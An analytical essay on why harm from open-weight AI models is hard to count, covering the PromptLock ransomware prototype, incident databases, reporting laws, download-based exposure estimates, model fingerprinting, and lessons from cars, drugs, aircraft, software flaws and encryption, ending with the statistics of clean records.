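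PromptLock came from a laboratory at New York University. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the researchers uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files, during routine testing and did not mark it as academic work. It did not work outside the laboratory. ESET updated its announcement on 3 September, after the researchers contacted it, but still described its samples as the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

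Investigators had unusually good evidence in this case because they had the program itself. It contained the instructions for the model and the model's name, so they knew that AI was involved and which model it was. They could not tell from the file who had made it or why. A criminal who wanted to hide the model's identity could have removed the name.

If criminals had used PromptLock, assessing its harm would also have required asking what they would have done without it. Criminals ran ransomware for years before language models existed. They could also have used a closed model. iTnews reports that a complete run through commercial services cost the researchers about $0.70, so an open-weight model would have saved criminals very little money. Its main advantage would have been that no provider could watch them. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), the university team's paper, concluded that such attacks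 are viable "even with modest open-weight models". It also acknowledged that the prototype could not spread through a network and had no advanced ways to avoid detection.

PromptLock therefore belongs in a list of demonstrated capabilities, not in a count of harms. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) correctly describes it as a prototype that nobody had used maliciously. Anyone compiling a list from late August headlines would probably have counted it as a criminal threat and had to correct the entry later.

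### How 1,000 events become two records

Most misuse leaves weaker evidence than PromptLock did. To count an event as harm caused by a particular model, somebody has to notice it, establish that AI was involved, identify the model and judge what would have happened without it. Each step depends on the one before, so the share of events that can be counted shrinks at every step.

Suppose that people use one open-weight model in 1,000 harmful acts in a year. The percentages below are invented.

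| Step | Share that gets through | Events left |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the harm | 40% | 400 |
| Somebody establishes that AI was involved | 25% | 100 |
| Investigators identify the model | 10% | 10 |
| They have enough evidence to judge what would have happened without it | 50% | 5 |
| They conclude that the model made the difference | 40% | 2 |

The last step, unlike the others, removes events that should not count as added harm. If 40% of the 1,000 acts would not have happened without the model, then 400 acts count as added harm, and the record contains two of them.

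Nobody can recover the true number by multiplying the recorded number by 200, because in reality the shares are unknown and the losses are not random. An offender who works alone, runs the model at home and deletes the files will rarely appear in the record. The Internet Watch Foundation points out that offenders can often remove the information in an image file that shows which model produced it. Careful offenders are more likely to do this. The cases that investigators solve therefore overrepresent careless people and events that left a program or a server behind.

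Trends in the record can also mislead. If investigators learned to identify the model in 20% of cases instead of 10%, the number of identified cases would double from 10 to 20 without any change in people's behaviour. Counts this small are also sensitive to mistakes, since a single false case like PromptLock would raise the original count by 10%.

### Why closed models may look worse

The provider of a closed model can skip the hardest steps because it sees the requests, so when it notices misuse, it already knows that AI was involved and which model was used. Suppose people commit another 1,000 harmful acts with a closed model, and its provider notices 15% of them and publishes one in five of those. This gives 30 public cases, three times the 10 for the open-weight model, although the harm is the same.

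News coverage of PromptLock showed this difference. The Infosecurity Magazine article that corrected the story also described a criminal who had used Claude to develop and distribute several kinds of ransomware. OODA Loop's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* mentions extortion carried out with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with demands exceeding $500,000. The public knew of these cases because Anthropic found them on its own service and published them. If the same people had used an open-weight model on their own computers, no company would have had logs of that use.

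OpenAI also publishes such reports, and said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since February 2024. These reports are valuable because the developer can describe what the users asked for and how far they got. But the developer chooses which cases to publish, and some involve accounts it closed before they did much damage, so the reports mix harms with failed attempts. Cases involving open-weight models, by contrast, tend to surface only after an incident.

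The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, because offenders who avoid closed services to escape monitoring, like those on the forums studied by the Internet Watch Foundation, shift harm from closed models to open ones. A fair comparison would need cases found in the same way for both kinds of model, for instance from a random sample of computers seized by police. No such sample appears to be public.

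### Who keeps the counts

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that began in 2020, relies on news reports that people submit and editors review. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. Each entry names the alleged developer and deployer of the system and the people harmed. Many entries about deepfakes list the developer as unknown because reporters could not find out which tool somebody had used. The database can show that a kind of harm has occurred, but its totals rise with press interest as well as with harm.

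The OECD's monitor collects news reports automatically and uses AI to label each event as an incident, where harm has occurred, or a hazard, where it might. This covers far more news than human editors could, but it also makes mistakes. For example, in *Unmoderated by Design*, a study by the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) asked nine image-editing models used on Hugging Face to undress a woman in a picture, and seven did. Such tools do have real victims, but this picture was AI-generated, so the test harmed no real person. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) nevertheless labels the study an incident, because it says the tools had produced sexual images without consent, including images of minors. Requests involving minors did occur in a separate AI Forensics experiment, but that experiment returned only error messages.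 The automated summary appears to have merged the two experiments.

Legal duties to report could eventually produce better data, because they do not depend on journalists. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Members of the public can also submit reports. The law covers several kinds of loss of control, as well as harm from catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents without undue delay, and the accompanying code of practice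 allows 2 to 15 days depending on the harm.

All three laws are poorly suited to open-weight models because they place the main reporting duty on the developer, who may never hear about an attack carried out on someone else's computer. The EU's code suggests that developers look at police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, so developers' reports about open-weight models will often have the same gaps as those sources. If someone else has fine-tuned the model, it may also be unclear whether the original developer has to report anything.

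The compute thresholds leave a larger gap. Image generators account for most of the documented harm from open-weight models, and training one generally takes far less computing than any of the three thresholds. Even without a threshold, SB 53's definition would not cover an individual deepfake or an ordinary ransomware attack. These laws are meant to detect early signs of catastrophe, so counts of everyday harm have to come from other sources.

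| Source | How cases enter | Main gap for open-weight models | Public results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit news reports, editors review them | Cases without press coverage or a known model | A searchable list, with 233 incidents for 2024 |
| OECD monitor | Software collects and labels news | The same, with labelling mistakes added | A continuously updated list |
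| Developers' threat reports | The provider watches its own service | Anything people run on their own machines | Selected cases, mostly involving closed models |
| SB 53 | Developers and the public report to California | Smaller models and harm short of a catastrophe | None: the first anonymised summary is due in 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Developers report to New York | Much the same as in California | None: the duty begins on 1 January 2027 |
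| EU AI Act | Developers report to the EU's AI Office | Most image models, and incidents the developer never hears about | No public total appears to exist |

### Downloads, hosted use and derivative models

Even a perfect count of harms from open-weight models would not give a harm rate, because nobody knows the exposure, meaning the total amount of use. Ten harmful acts would be alarming among a thousand uses of a model but not among a billion.

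Download counts are the easiest figure to get. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was getting more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. The number of users could be lower or higher than that, because some servers download the same file every time they start and a single download can serve many people.

Websites also count downloads over different periods. Hugging Face counts the past month, while Civitai counts the model's whole lifetime. Hawkins and colleagues compared versions of the image model Stable Diffusion whose names advertised sexual content. These had 412,207 downloads on Hugging Face and 305,355 on Civitai. If the monthly rate held for a year, Hugging Face would have 4.9 million downloads, 16 times Civitai's lifetime figure. When users moved the banned deepfake models from one site to the other, the new copies would have started with no downloads,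 so adding the two sites' figures would count some models twice and miss part of their download history.

Companies that host open-weight models can measure actual requests. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, publishes the number of tokens each model processes. These counts reflect real use, but only by people willing to send their requests through a company, which probably excludes those who picked an open-weight model to avoid being watched.

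To observe what some users of hosted models want, AI Forensics put its own image-editing tools on Hugging Face, logged the requests and returned an error message each time. After removing duplicates, Bouchaud and Semenzin had 1,081 requests from one week, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise a person in a picture, and 6.7%, or about 53, concerned a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73% as a lower bound because they had not advertised the tools for sexual use, but two effects may have inflated the sexual share. If several people typed "remove background", removing duplicates would have left only one of those requests, and people who received an error may have tried again in different words. The result also applies only to image editing, not to chatbots or programming models. It is still one of the few direct observations of how people try to use open-weight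 models, and the number of requests about children is alarming whatever the exact percentage.

The number of derivative models, the modified versions that people publish, shows how much activity surrounds a release. Hugging Face hosted about 1.2 million models of all kinds when Hawkins and colleagues wrote their study and over 2.9 million by July 2026. Wagner and Cetinić (2026), in *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI*, collected data on more than 230,000 models and 40 million user-generated images from Civitai alone. But a count of models does not show how much each one is used or how many people make them. The 34,439 celebrity models averaged 433 downloads each, while the hundred most popular averaged about 14,300. One user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models.

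Comparisons of harm rates depend heavily on the choice of denominator, as an invented example shows. Suppose a closed service has 30 recorded harms in a billion conversations, or 0.03 per million, and an open-weight model has 10 recorded harms and 3 million downloads. If the average download leads to 10 conversations, the open model's rate is 0.33 per million conversations, 11 times the closed service's. If it leads to 1,000, the rate is 0.0033 per million, a ninth of the closed service's. Researchers might narrow this range by asking a random sample of users how often they run the models they download, although people who misuse them would have good reason to lie.

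### What model fingerprinting could add

Methods for recognising a model could help with the third step, identifying which model somebody used. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks, which are marks that the developer adds deliberately. Some depend on the software that produces the output, and a user running the model at home can switch that software off. Others are part of the weights, either as an unusual behaviour that the developer can test for or as a faint pattern in the numbers. Developers still have trouble making these marks both hard to remove and hard to notice.

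The other approach, heritage inference, needs no cooperation from the developer. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to those of the model it came from, so researchers can compare two models' weights and test statistically whether they were trained independently. Researchers have also used these comparisons to reconstruct family trees of models.

A website could compare weights to recognise a banned model uploaded under a new name, or to count the derivatives of a release accurately. The police could use the same method on a seized computer. But most investigators have only a picture, a message or a piece of malicious code, so comparing weights doesn't help them. They would need a watermark that carries over into the model's output and survives editing.

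False matches also add up when somebody searches a whole website. If a test wrongly matches 0.1% of unrelated models, a search through 2.9 million produces about 2,900 false matches. That many might be acceptable when estimating the size of a model family with tens of thousands of members. But if a harmful model has only 50 copies, nearly every match would be wrong, and somebody would have to check them all by another method.

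In the example with 1,000 events, if fingerprinting raised the share of identified models from 10% to 50%, the final record would grow from 2 cases to 10, even though people had noticed no more harm. A plot of the yearly totals would appear to show harm rising fivefold in the year the method came into use, unless the people keeping the record also noted when and how their methods had changed. Fingerprinting also would not measure how often people use a model or show what an offender would have done without it.

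## How evidence of harm built up for cars, drugs, aircraft and software

Records of harm were once just as patchy for other technologies. In the 1910s nobody knew how far Americans drove, and in the 1950s a doctor who suspected that a new drug was injuring patients had no office to report it to. Governments and industries developed measures good enough to act on, but this usually took decades and often followed a disaster.

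### Cars and deaths per mile

The US National Safety Council (NSC), a non-profit, has figures for motor-vehicle deaths going back to 1913. It has no rate per mile before 1923, the first year for which anyone estimated how far Americans drove. 18.65 people died for every 100 million miles driven that year. The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.12, according to NSC's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026).

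Since 1975 the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, has kept a census of every crash on a public road that kills someone within 30 days. States compile the entries from police reports and other records, so the count does not depend on drivers or carmakers choosing to report. Another federal agency estimates the miles driven. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025 and 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. The council's figures are slightly higher because it also counts deaths up to a year after a crash and deaths off public roads.

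The 2020 figures show why the denominator matters. Road deaths rose by 7.3% that year, but people drove less, so deaths per mile rose by about 21%.

Researchers have used the census to estimate how many lives seat-belt laws and higher drinking ages saved. But a single faulty product hardly changes the national death rate. US investigators linked about 270 deaths, most of them in the 1990s, to Firestone tyres that came apart, mainly on Ford Explorers. Roughly 400,000 Americans died on the roads in that decade, so the tyres accounted for less than 0.1% of those deaths. In 2000 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to send NHTSA regular data on injury claims and complaints. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect.

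Researchers had a usable measure of the risk from driverless cars much sooner, because they could compare them with human drivers and NHTSA made crash reports compulsory in 2021. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US areas, also publishes its mileage. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. At the benchmark rate for those areas, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death over that distance. Waymo had about 3, which is 95% fewer.

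The company did this analysis itself, although outsiders can check it against the public crash reports. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal paper, made the same kind of comparison over 56.7 million miles. The human benchmark is imperfect because people often don't report crashes to the police. Waymo assumes 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, raises the human rate to account for them, and finds that its own cars have 82% fewer injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%.

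### Drugs and reports of side effects

In October 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and doctors also recommended it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, in about 10,000 children. No country had a national system for collecting reports of such effects, but these malformations were otherwise so rare that a few cases in one clinic were enough to alarm a doctor. Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, and William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, each noticed the pattern in 1961, and the company withdrew the drug that November, four years after its launch.

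In 1962 the US Congress required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked and to report adverse effects. Britain opened its Yellow Card scheme for doctors in 1964, and the World Health Organization began to pool national reports in 1968. Today a US manufacturer has 15 days to report a reaction that is serious and unexpected. Doctors mostly report voluntarily, and Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies found that, in the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported.

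Regulators therefore can't calculate a true rate of side effects from these reports. They look instead for disproportionality, which means that one kind of reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. Take an invented database of 201,000 reports:

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 199,000 | 200,000 |

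The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

PRR = (20 / 1,000) / (1,000 / 200,000) = 2% / 0.5% = 4

If Drug X were typical, only about 5 of its 1,000 reports would concern liver failure. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 2.6 to 6.2. A common rule of thumb is to investigate a drug and a reaction when the ratio is at least 2, at least three reports link them, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts differ from those expected by chance, is at least 4. For Drug X and liver failure, the chi-squared statistic is about 44.

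A ratio of 4 does not mean that Drug X makes liver failure four times as likely. Doctors may prescribe it to people whose livers are already diseased, or they may report more cases because of a news story. If publicity brought in 20 more reports of liver failure, the ratio would rise to 7.8 even though the drug had not changed.

The method's great advantage is that it needs no exposure data. If doctors reported only half as many reactions of every kind to Drug X, the 20 and the 1,000 would both halve and the ratio would still be 4. Investigators could use the same calculation to see whether an AI model appears unusually often in reports of extortion, for example. But they would have to identify the model involved in each case, and do so about equally often for every kind of harm. That is doubtful, since a malicious program may contain a model's name but a picture usually doesn't.

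Reports of individual cases are a poor way to detect a harm that is already common. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in the US in 1999. In a trial published the next year, people taking it had more heart attacks than people taking an older painkiller, naproxen, but Merck argued that naproxen had protected the comparison group. That argument could not explain the results of a trial against a placebo in September 2004, which found 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug after about 80 million people had taken it. A team led by David Graham of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US.

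Each of those cases looked ordinary to the doctor who treated it, because older people often have heart attacks. Only a comparison group could reveal the excess. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require safety studies after approval and told it to build a system for searching insurance and hospital records. Phishing and ransomware attacks are also common, so extra cases would not stand out either.

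### Aircraft and near misses

Air crashes are rare and conspicuous, and investigators can trace each one to a particular machine. Since 1926, US law has required the government to investigate them and publish the causes. An international standard followed in 1951. Under it, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Regulators can order airlines to repair or ground every aircraft of the same type.

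Investigators can learn a great deal from one crash, but regulators do not always act on the findings. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the design. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the deaths to 346. Regulators then grounded the type, and the US grounding lasted 20 months.

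A crash also led to the system for reporting near misses. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

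In 1976 the FAA and NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System to everyone in the industry. Pilots and controllers send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing anything. The FAA waives the penalty for most unintentional violations if the person reports within 10 days. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

Near misses are valuable because fatal airline accidents have become too rare to reveal most hazards. The airline association IATA counted seven in 40.6 million flights in 2024. NASA warns against using its near-miss reports to estimate how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. Crews can still learn from the reports about a confusing instruction before it contributes to a fatal accident.

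A similar system for open-weight models could collect failed attempts at misuse and alarming test results. Model hosts, security firms and outside testers could all contribute, and some might be more willing if the law protected them from penalties. But the people who know most about a misuse are usually the ones committing it. A fraudster running a model at home has no motive comparable to that of pilots, who report their mistakes partly for their own safety.

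### Software flaws and the attacks that use them

Software is the closest comparison, because anyone can copy a program as easily as a set of weights and nobody knows how many copies are running. People mostly count its vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use to break into a system.

Since 1999 the non-profit MITRE has kept a public list, funded by the US government, that gives each known software flaw a permanent identifier called a CVE number. Two companies discussing CVE-2025-68613 can be sure they mean the same flaw. The list gained 25,068 entries in 2022 (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023, *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*) and more than 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*).

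The US standards agency, NIST, adds details such as the affected products to submitted entries on software flaws, but it can no longer keep up (NIST, 2026). Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. In April 2026 the agency began analysing only priority entries and stopped routinely scoring the severity of flaws that the submitter had already scored.

Software flaws have had severity scores since 2005. The standard system, CVSS, rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easily an attacker could use it and how much damage would follow. It does not estimate how likely an attack is. Attackers ignore most flaws, severe or not. Jacobs and colleagues studied six and a half years of data from security firms' intrusion detectors and from decoy computers set up to attract attackers. They found attempts to exploit 6.4% of all published flaws.

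Companies fix only about 15% of their open software flaws in a month, so it matters which ones they fix first. Jacobs and colleagues calculated that a defender who fixed roughly the most severe 15% of all published flaws would have covered 33.5% of those that attackers went after in December 2022. Choosing at random would have covered about 15%, so ranking by severity helped, but only modestly.

Jacobs and colleagues helped develop an alternative, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). It estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and updates the estimate daily using evidence such as published attack code and earlier attacks. With the same amount of fixing, the third version covered 90.4% of the flaws under attack.

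In 2021, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, took a more direct approach and began publishing a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Federal agencies must fix each one by a deadline. The list is reliable but far from complete. In December 2022, it contained only 5.9% of the flaws for which Jacobs and colleagues had evidence of attacks. It had grown to 1,807 entries by 30 November 2026, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Catalog Comparison*.

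EPSS performs much worse when it has to predict which flaws CISA will add to its list. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, took each flaw's scores from 30 days after its publication, picked the top 5% by each method, and checked which flaws CISA listed in the next 180 days. They excluded flaws already on the list.

| Flaws published | Later listed by CISA | Caught by severity | Caught by EPSS | Missed by both |
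|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Random picks would have caught about 2 of the 40. The 2026 group is too small to rank the methods, and a different way of breaking ties could have reversed their order. Ties are a serious weakness of severity scores. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of the 1,919 places went to flaws that all scored 9.8, so the score gave no basis for choosing which of them to fix.

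CVE-2025-68613, one of the software vulnerabilities in the study, illustrates what new evidence adds. A week after it was published, it had an estimated 3.5% chance of being attacked within a month. By day 30 the estimate had risen to 63.8%, and CISA listed the vulnerability after 82 days. Between day 7 and day 30, the severity score that the researchers used fell from 9.9 to 8.8, only because a rating from a different organisation had become available.

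EPSS forecasts often rise late or not at all when a flaw is attacked. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that fewer than 20% of the flaws on CISA's list had a forecast above 50% at any time before CISA added them, and 22.4% had no forecast before then. EPSS is still improving, according to *EPSS V5 Is Here* by Empirical Security, the firm that builds it. The version released in June 2026 scored 0.633 on a test where guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect score is 1, up from 0.514 for the previous version on the same data.

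Even with these tools, people can disagree about whether attacks are increasing. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. But KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions to CISA's list by 27 November, 45% more than in the same part of 2025. The percentage can fall while the number of attacked flaws rises, because people are publishing many more flaws. VulnCheck and CISA also set different standards of evidence. From January to June, CISA added 146 flaws, less than a third of VulnCheck's total.

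Tests of dangerous capability in AI models are roughly comparable to severity scores for software vulnerabilities. They estimate what somebody could do with a model, but nobody has been able to check those estimates against a list of what people have done. In software, CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited came 22 years after the first CVE numbers.

### What made the evidence accumulate

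Five conditions helped people build these records, although no technology met all of them fully.

| Condition | Cars | Drugs | Aircraft | Software flaws | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, identifiable product | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 1999 | Original files yes, modified copies and outputs often not |
| Known exposure | Miles driven | Prescriptions and sales | Flights | Mostly unknown | Mostly unknown |
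| Compulsory reports | Police and carmakers | Manufacturers | Airlines | Few until 2026 | Some developers, mainly for catastrophic risks |
| Frequent harm, visible case by case | Yes | Yes for rare conditions, no for common ones | Visible but rare | Frequent, partly visible | Varies widely |
| Power to recall or repair | Recall | Withdrawal | Grounding | Patch | None over downloaded copies |

Open-weight models could come closer to meeting the identity condition more easily than the others. Anyone can identify a released model exactly by calculating its hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. A public catalogue could link each hash to the model's developer, date and test results. But fine-tuning produces a new file with a new hash, and an investigator who has only the model's output cannot calculate the hash. A CVE number works better because an attack on a particular flaw often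 leaves a recognisable pattern in network traffic.

Compulsory reporting works best when the people who must report already see the harm in their work. Police attend fatal crashes whether or not the carmaker knows about them, whereas the new AI laws rely mainly on developers to report. Police could instead record which AI tools they find on seized computers. Compulsory reporting is also recent in software. From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it.

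Some uses of a model cause more visible harm than others. Sexual images of real people are most like road deaths, because they are frequent and each has a victim. Fraud and phishing are frequent too, but a victim can't tell whether a model wrote the message. A biological attack would be highly visible, but it would take a series of such disasters to build up statistics.

The history of software is somewhat encouraging because defenders built useful measures without knowing exposure and with few compulsory reports. They used shared identifiers and sensors that recorded attempted attacks, whether or not they succeeded. The fake image editors that AI Forensics put on Hugging Face worked on the same principle as the decoy computers that supply data to EPSS. Researchers could run such decoys continuously and for more kinds of model, but the decoys would still miss anyone who works offline.

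The long delays are less encouraging. The first death rate per mile came 15 years after Ford's Model T, and the census of fatal crashes came 52 years after that. Aviation's system for reporting near misses came 50 years after the first US law on air accidents. Cars and aircraft changed slowly enough for old data to remain useful, but open-weight models went from failing to build real exploits to building them during 2026.

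### The comparison with encryption

Other commenters to NTIA thought history showed that governments tend to overestimate the danger of letting people have a technology. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, urged policymakers to learn from past debates over encryption and argued that limits on open models would slow innovation without effectively reducing risk.

In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Chilson and Whitehair write that strong encryption spread abroad anyway. In 1996 a federal court held that source code is protected speech, and President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list. Chilson and Whitehair argue that model weights deserve the same protection because weights also communicate instructions to a computer.

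For a long time, the evidence suggested that officials had exaggerated the risk that encryption would stop the police from listening to criminals. According to US court reports, encryption got in the way of 41 of about 3,600 wiretaps in 2013, and the police were unable to decipher only nine of those. The restrictions on encryption also did lasting damage, because companies had complied by building deliberately weak encryption into their products. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using it.

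But by 2019, after phones and messaging apps had begun to encrypt data by default, the courts reported more than 400 encrypted wiretaps, and the police could read few of them. Anyone who declared the question settled in 2013 would have relied on a reassuring count that was about to change. The later count still doesn't show that the restrictions were right, because online banking and private communication depend on strong encryption.

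Encryption also differs from a language model in that its designers know when they publish it that it protects data, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot be certain what users will be able to do with it. A model can also actively help with an attack, while encryption mostly helps an attacker to hide.

Controls on encryption failed largely because a competent programmer could write encryption software from a published description. Few organisations can train a frontier model, so controls on models might have held better. But as of 2026, several of those organisations are Chinese companies that publish their weights. This gives the commenters more reason to doubt that American restrictions can work, though the reason has little to do with encryption.

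### The comparison with open-source software

Open-source software has code that anyone may read, change and share. Chilson and Whitehair cite a 2024 review that found such software in 96% of 1,607 code bases from 17 industries, and an estimate that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without it. They conclude that NTIA should start by assuming that open weights also do more good than harm. SIIA says the overall lesson is that openness brought "greater rather than less safety", though it grants that models pose different risks.

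In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test computer took half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, and found that somebody had planted a backdoor in it. He warned people before most systems had installed the altered version. An outsider would have had much more trouble finding the backdoor if the program's code had been secret.

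Publishing source code does not guarantee that anyone will check it for flaws. The Heartbleed flaw was in OpenSSL, the open-source code that protects much of the web's traffic, for two years before researchers reported it in 2014. SIIA cites a 2011 article by Guido Schryen for its claim about safety. The article found that a supplier's policy on patches mattered more than whether its code was open.

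Model weights are also much harder to inspect than code. Nobody can read billions of numbers the way Freund could read the program to find the lines responsible. Open weights help outside researchers study a model's behaviour, as in the experiments on tampering, but the researchers usually can't identify a faulty part and replace it.

The comparison between software and open-weight models is weakest for repairs. People running a flawed program are the likely victims of an attack, so they have a strong reason to install the patch. When a developer publishes a safer version of a model, it reduces misuse only if the people misusing the old version switch to it, and they have good reason to keep the old one.

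Even software is often patched slowly. Tenable (2026), citing Verizon's annual study of data breaches, reports that the median time to patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. But a late patch still removes the flaw from the computer it is installed on, so the number of vulnerable machines shrinks over time, whereas the number of capable copies of an open-weight model shrinks only if people choose to delete them.

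Defenders can sometimes repair the target instead of the model. When GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into exploits, users who had installed the updates were safe from those attacks, even though the model could still write new ones. The experience of open-source software therefore remains relevant to computer security, as long as defenders can patch faster than attackers can use what they learn from the fixes. Defenders have no similar repair for someone whose face is already in a sexual image that other people have copied.

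## What years without a catastrophe can show

Nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty attack to an open-weight model. People who favour open release can fairly cite this, but how strongly it supports their case depends on how many such attacks would probably be on record if the models were dangerous.

What years without a catastrophe can show also depends on which events count. Here, a mass-casualty event is an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, the threshold in California's SB 53, and in which the attackers used an open-weight model. This definition excludes the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that an al-Qaeda-aligned group had researched bomb-making with ChatGPT, which is a closed model.

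### The rule of three

If something goes wrong with probability p on each occasion, the chance of n occasions in a row without trouble is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians ask how large p could be before such a clean run became implausible, which usually means less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, describes a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages. The probability that a page contains a typo is probably below 15%. After 200 clean pages the limit drops to 1.5%, but it never reaches zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise think an operation safe because nothing had gone wrong yet.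 Thirty operations without a death are still compatible with a death rate as high as 10%.

For events that can happen at any moment, n becomes the time or distance observed. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The US traffic death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the answer was 3 / (1.09 × 10^−8), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before companies sold them.

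Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026, almost exactly the required distance. But in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. One death raises the 3 in the formula to 4.74 and the required distance to about 435 million miles.

The observation period for open-weight models is much shorter. DeepSeek published the weights of V3 in December 2024, almost two years ago. If we count from then, the rule excludes only rates above 1.5 mass-casualty events a year (3 / 2).

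| True rate of events | Chance of two clean years | Clean years needed to exclude the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 a year | 5% | 2 |
| 1 a year | 14% | 3 |
| 1 every two years | 37% | 6 |
| 1 every ten years | 82% | 30 |
| 1 a century | 98% | 300 |

Even if attacks happened once every two years on average, which would be disastrous, the chance of seeing none, as in the actual record, would still be more than one in three.

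### How far a clean record should change someone's mind

The rule of three gives a limit but not a best estimate. For that we need Bayes' theorem, which combines the record with what somebody believed beforehand. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that open-weight models cause 0.5 mass-casualty events a year or 0.01. The chance of two clean years is e^−1, or 0.368, at the higher rate and e^−0.02, or 0.980, at the lower one. The probability of the higher rate after two clean years is therefore

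0.368 / (0.368 + 0.980) = 27%

This is a real change. The official's estimate of the chance of an attack in the following year falls from 20% to 11%.

But the calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed every event and identified the model. People would almost certainly notice a mass-casualty attack, but they could easily miss that the attackers had used an open-weight model. If investigators would recognise only one event in five, the official should expect 0.1 recorded events a year at the higher rate and 0.002 at the lower. The chances of recording no events in two years are then 0.819 and 0.996, and the probability of the higher rate falls only to 45%. Bringing it down to about 5% would take six years without a recorded event if investigators recognised every event, and about thirty if they recognised one in five.

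The starting belief matters even more than the detection rate:

| Probability of the higher rate beforehand | After two clean years, full detection | After two clean years, one event in five recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 8% |
| 50% | 27% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% | 88% |

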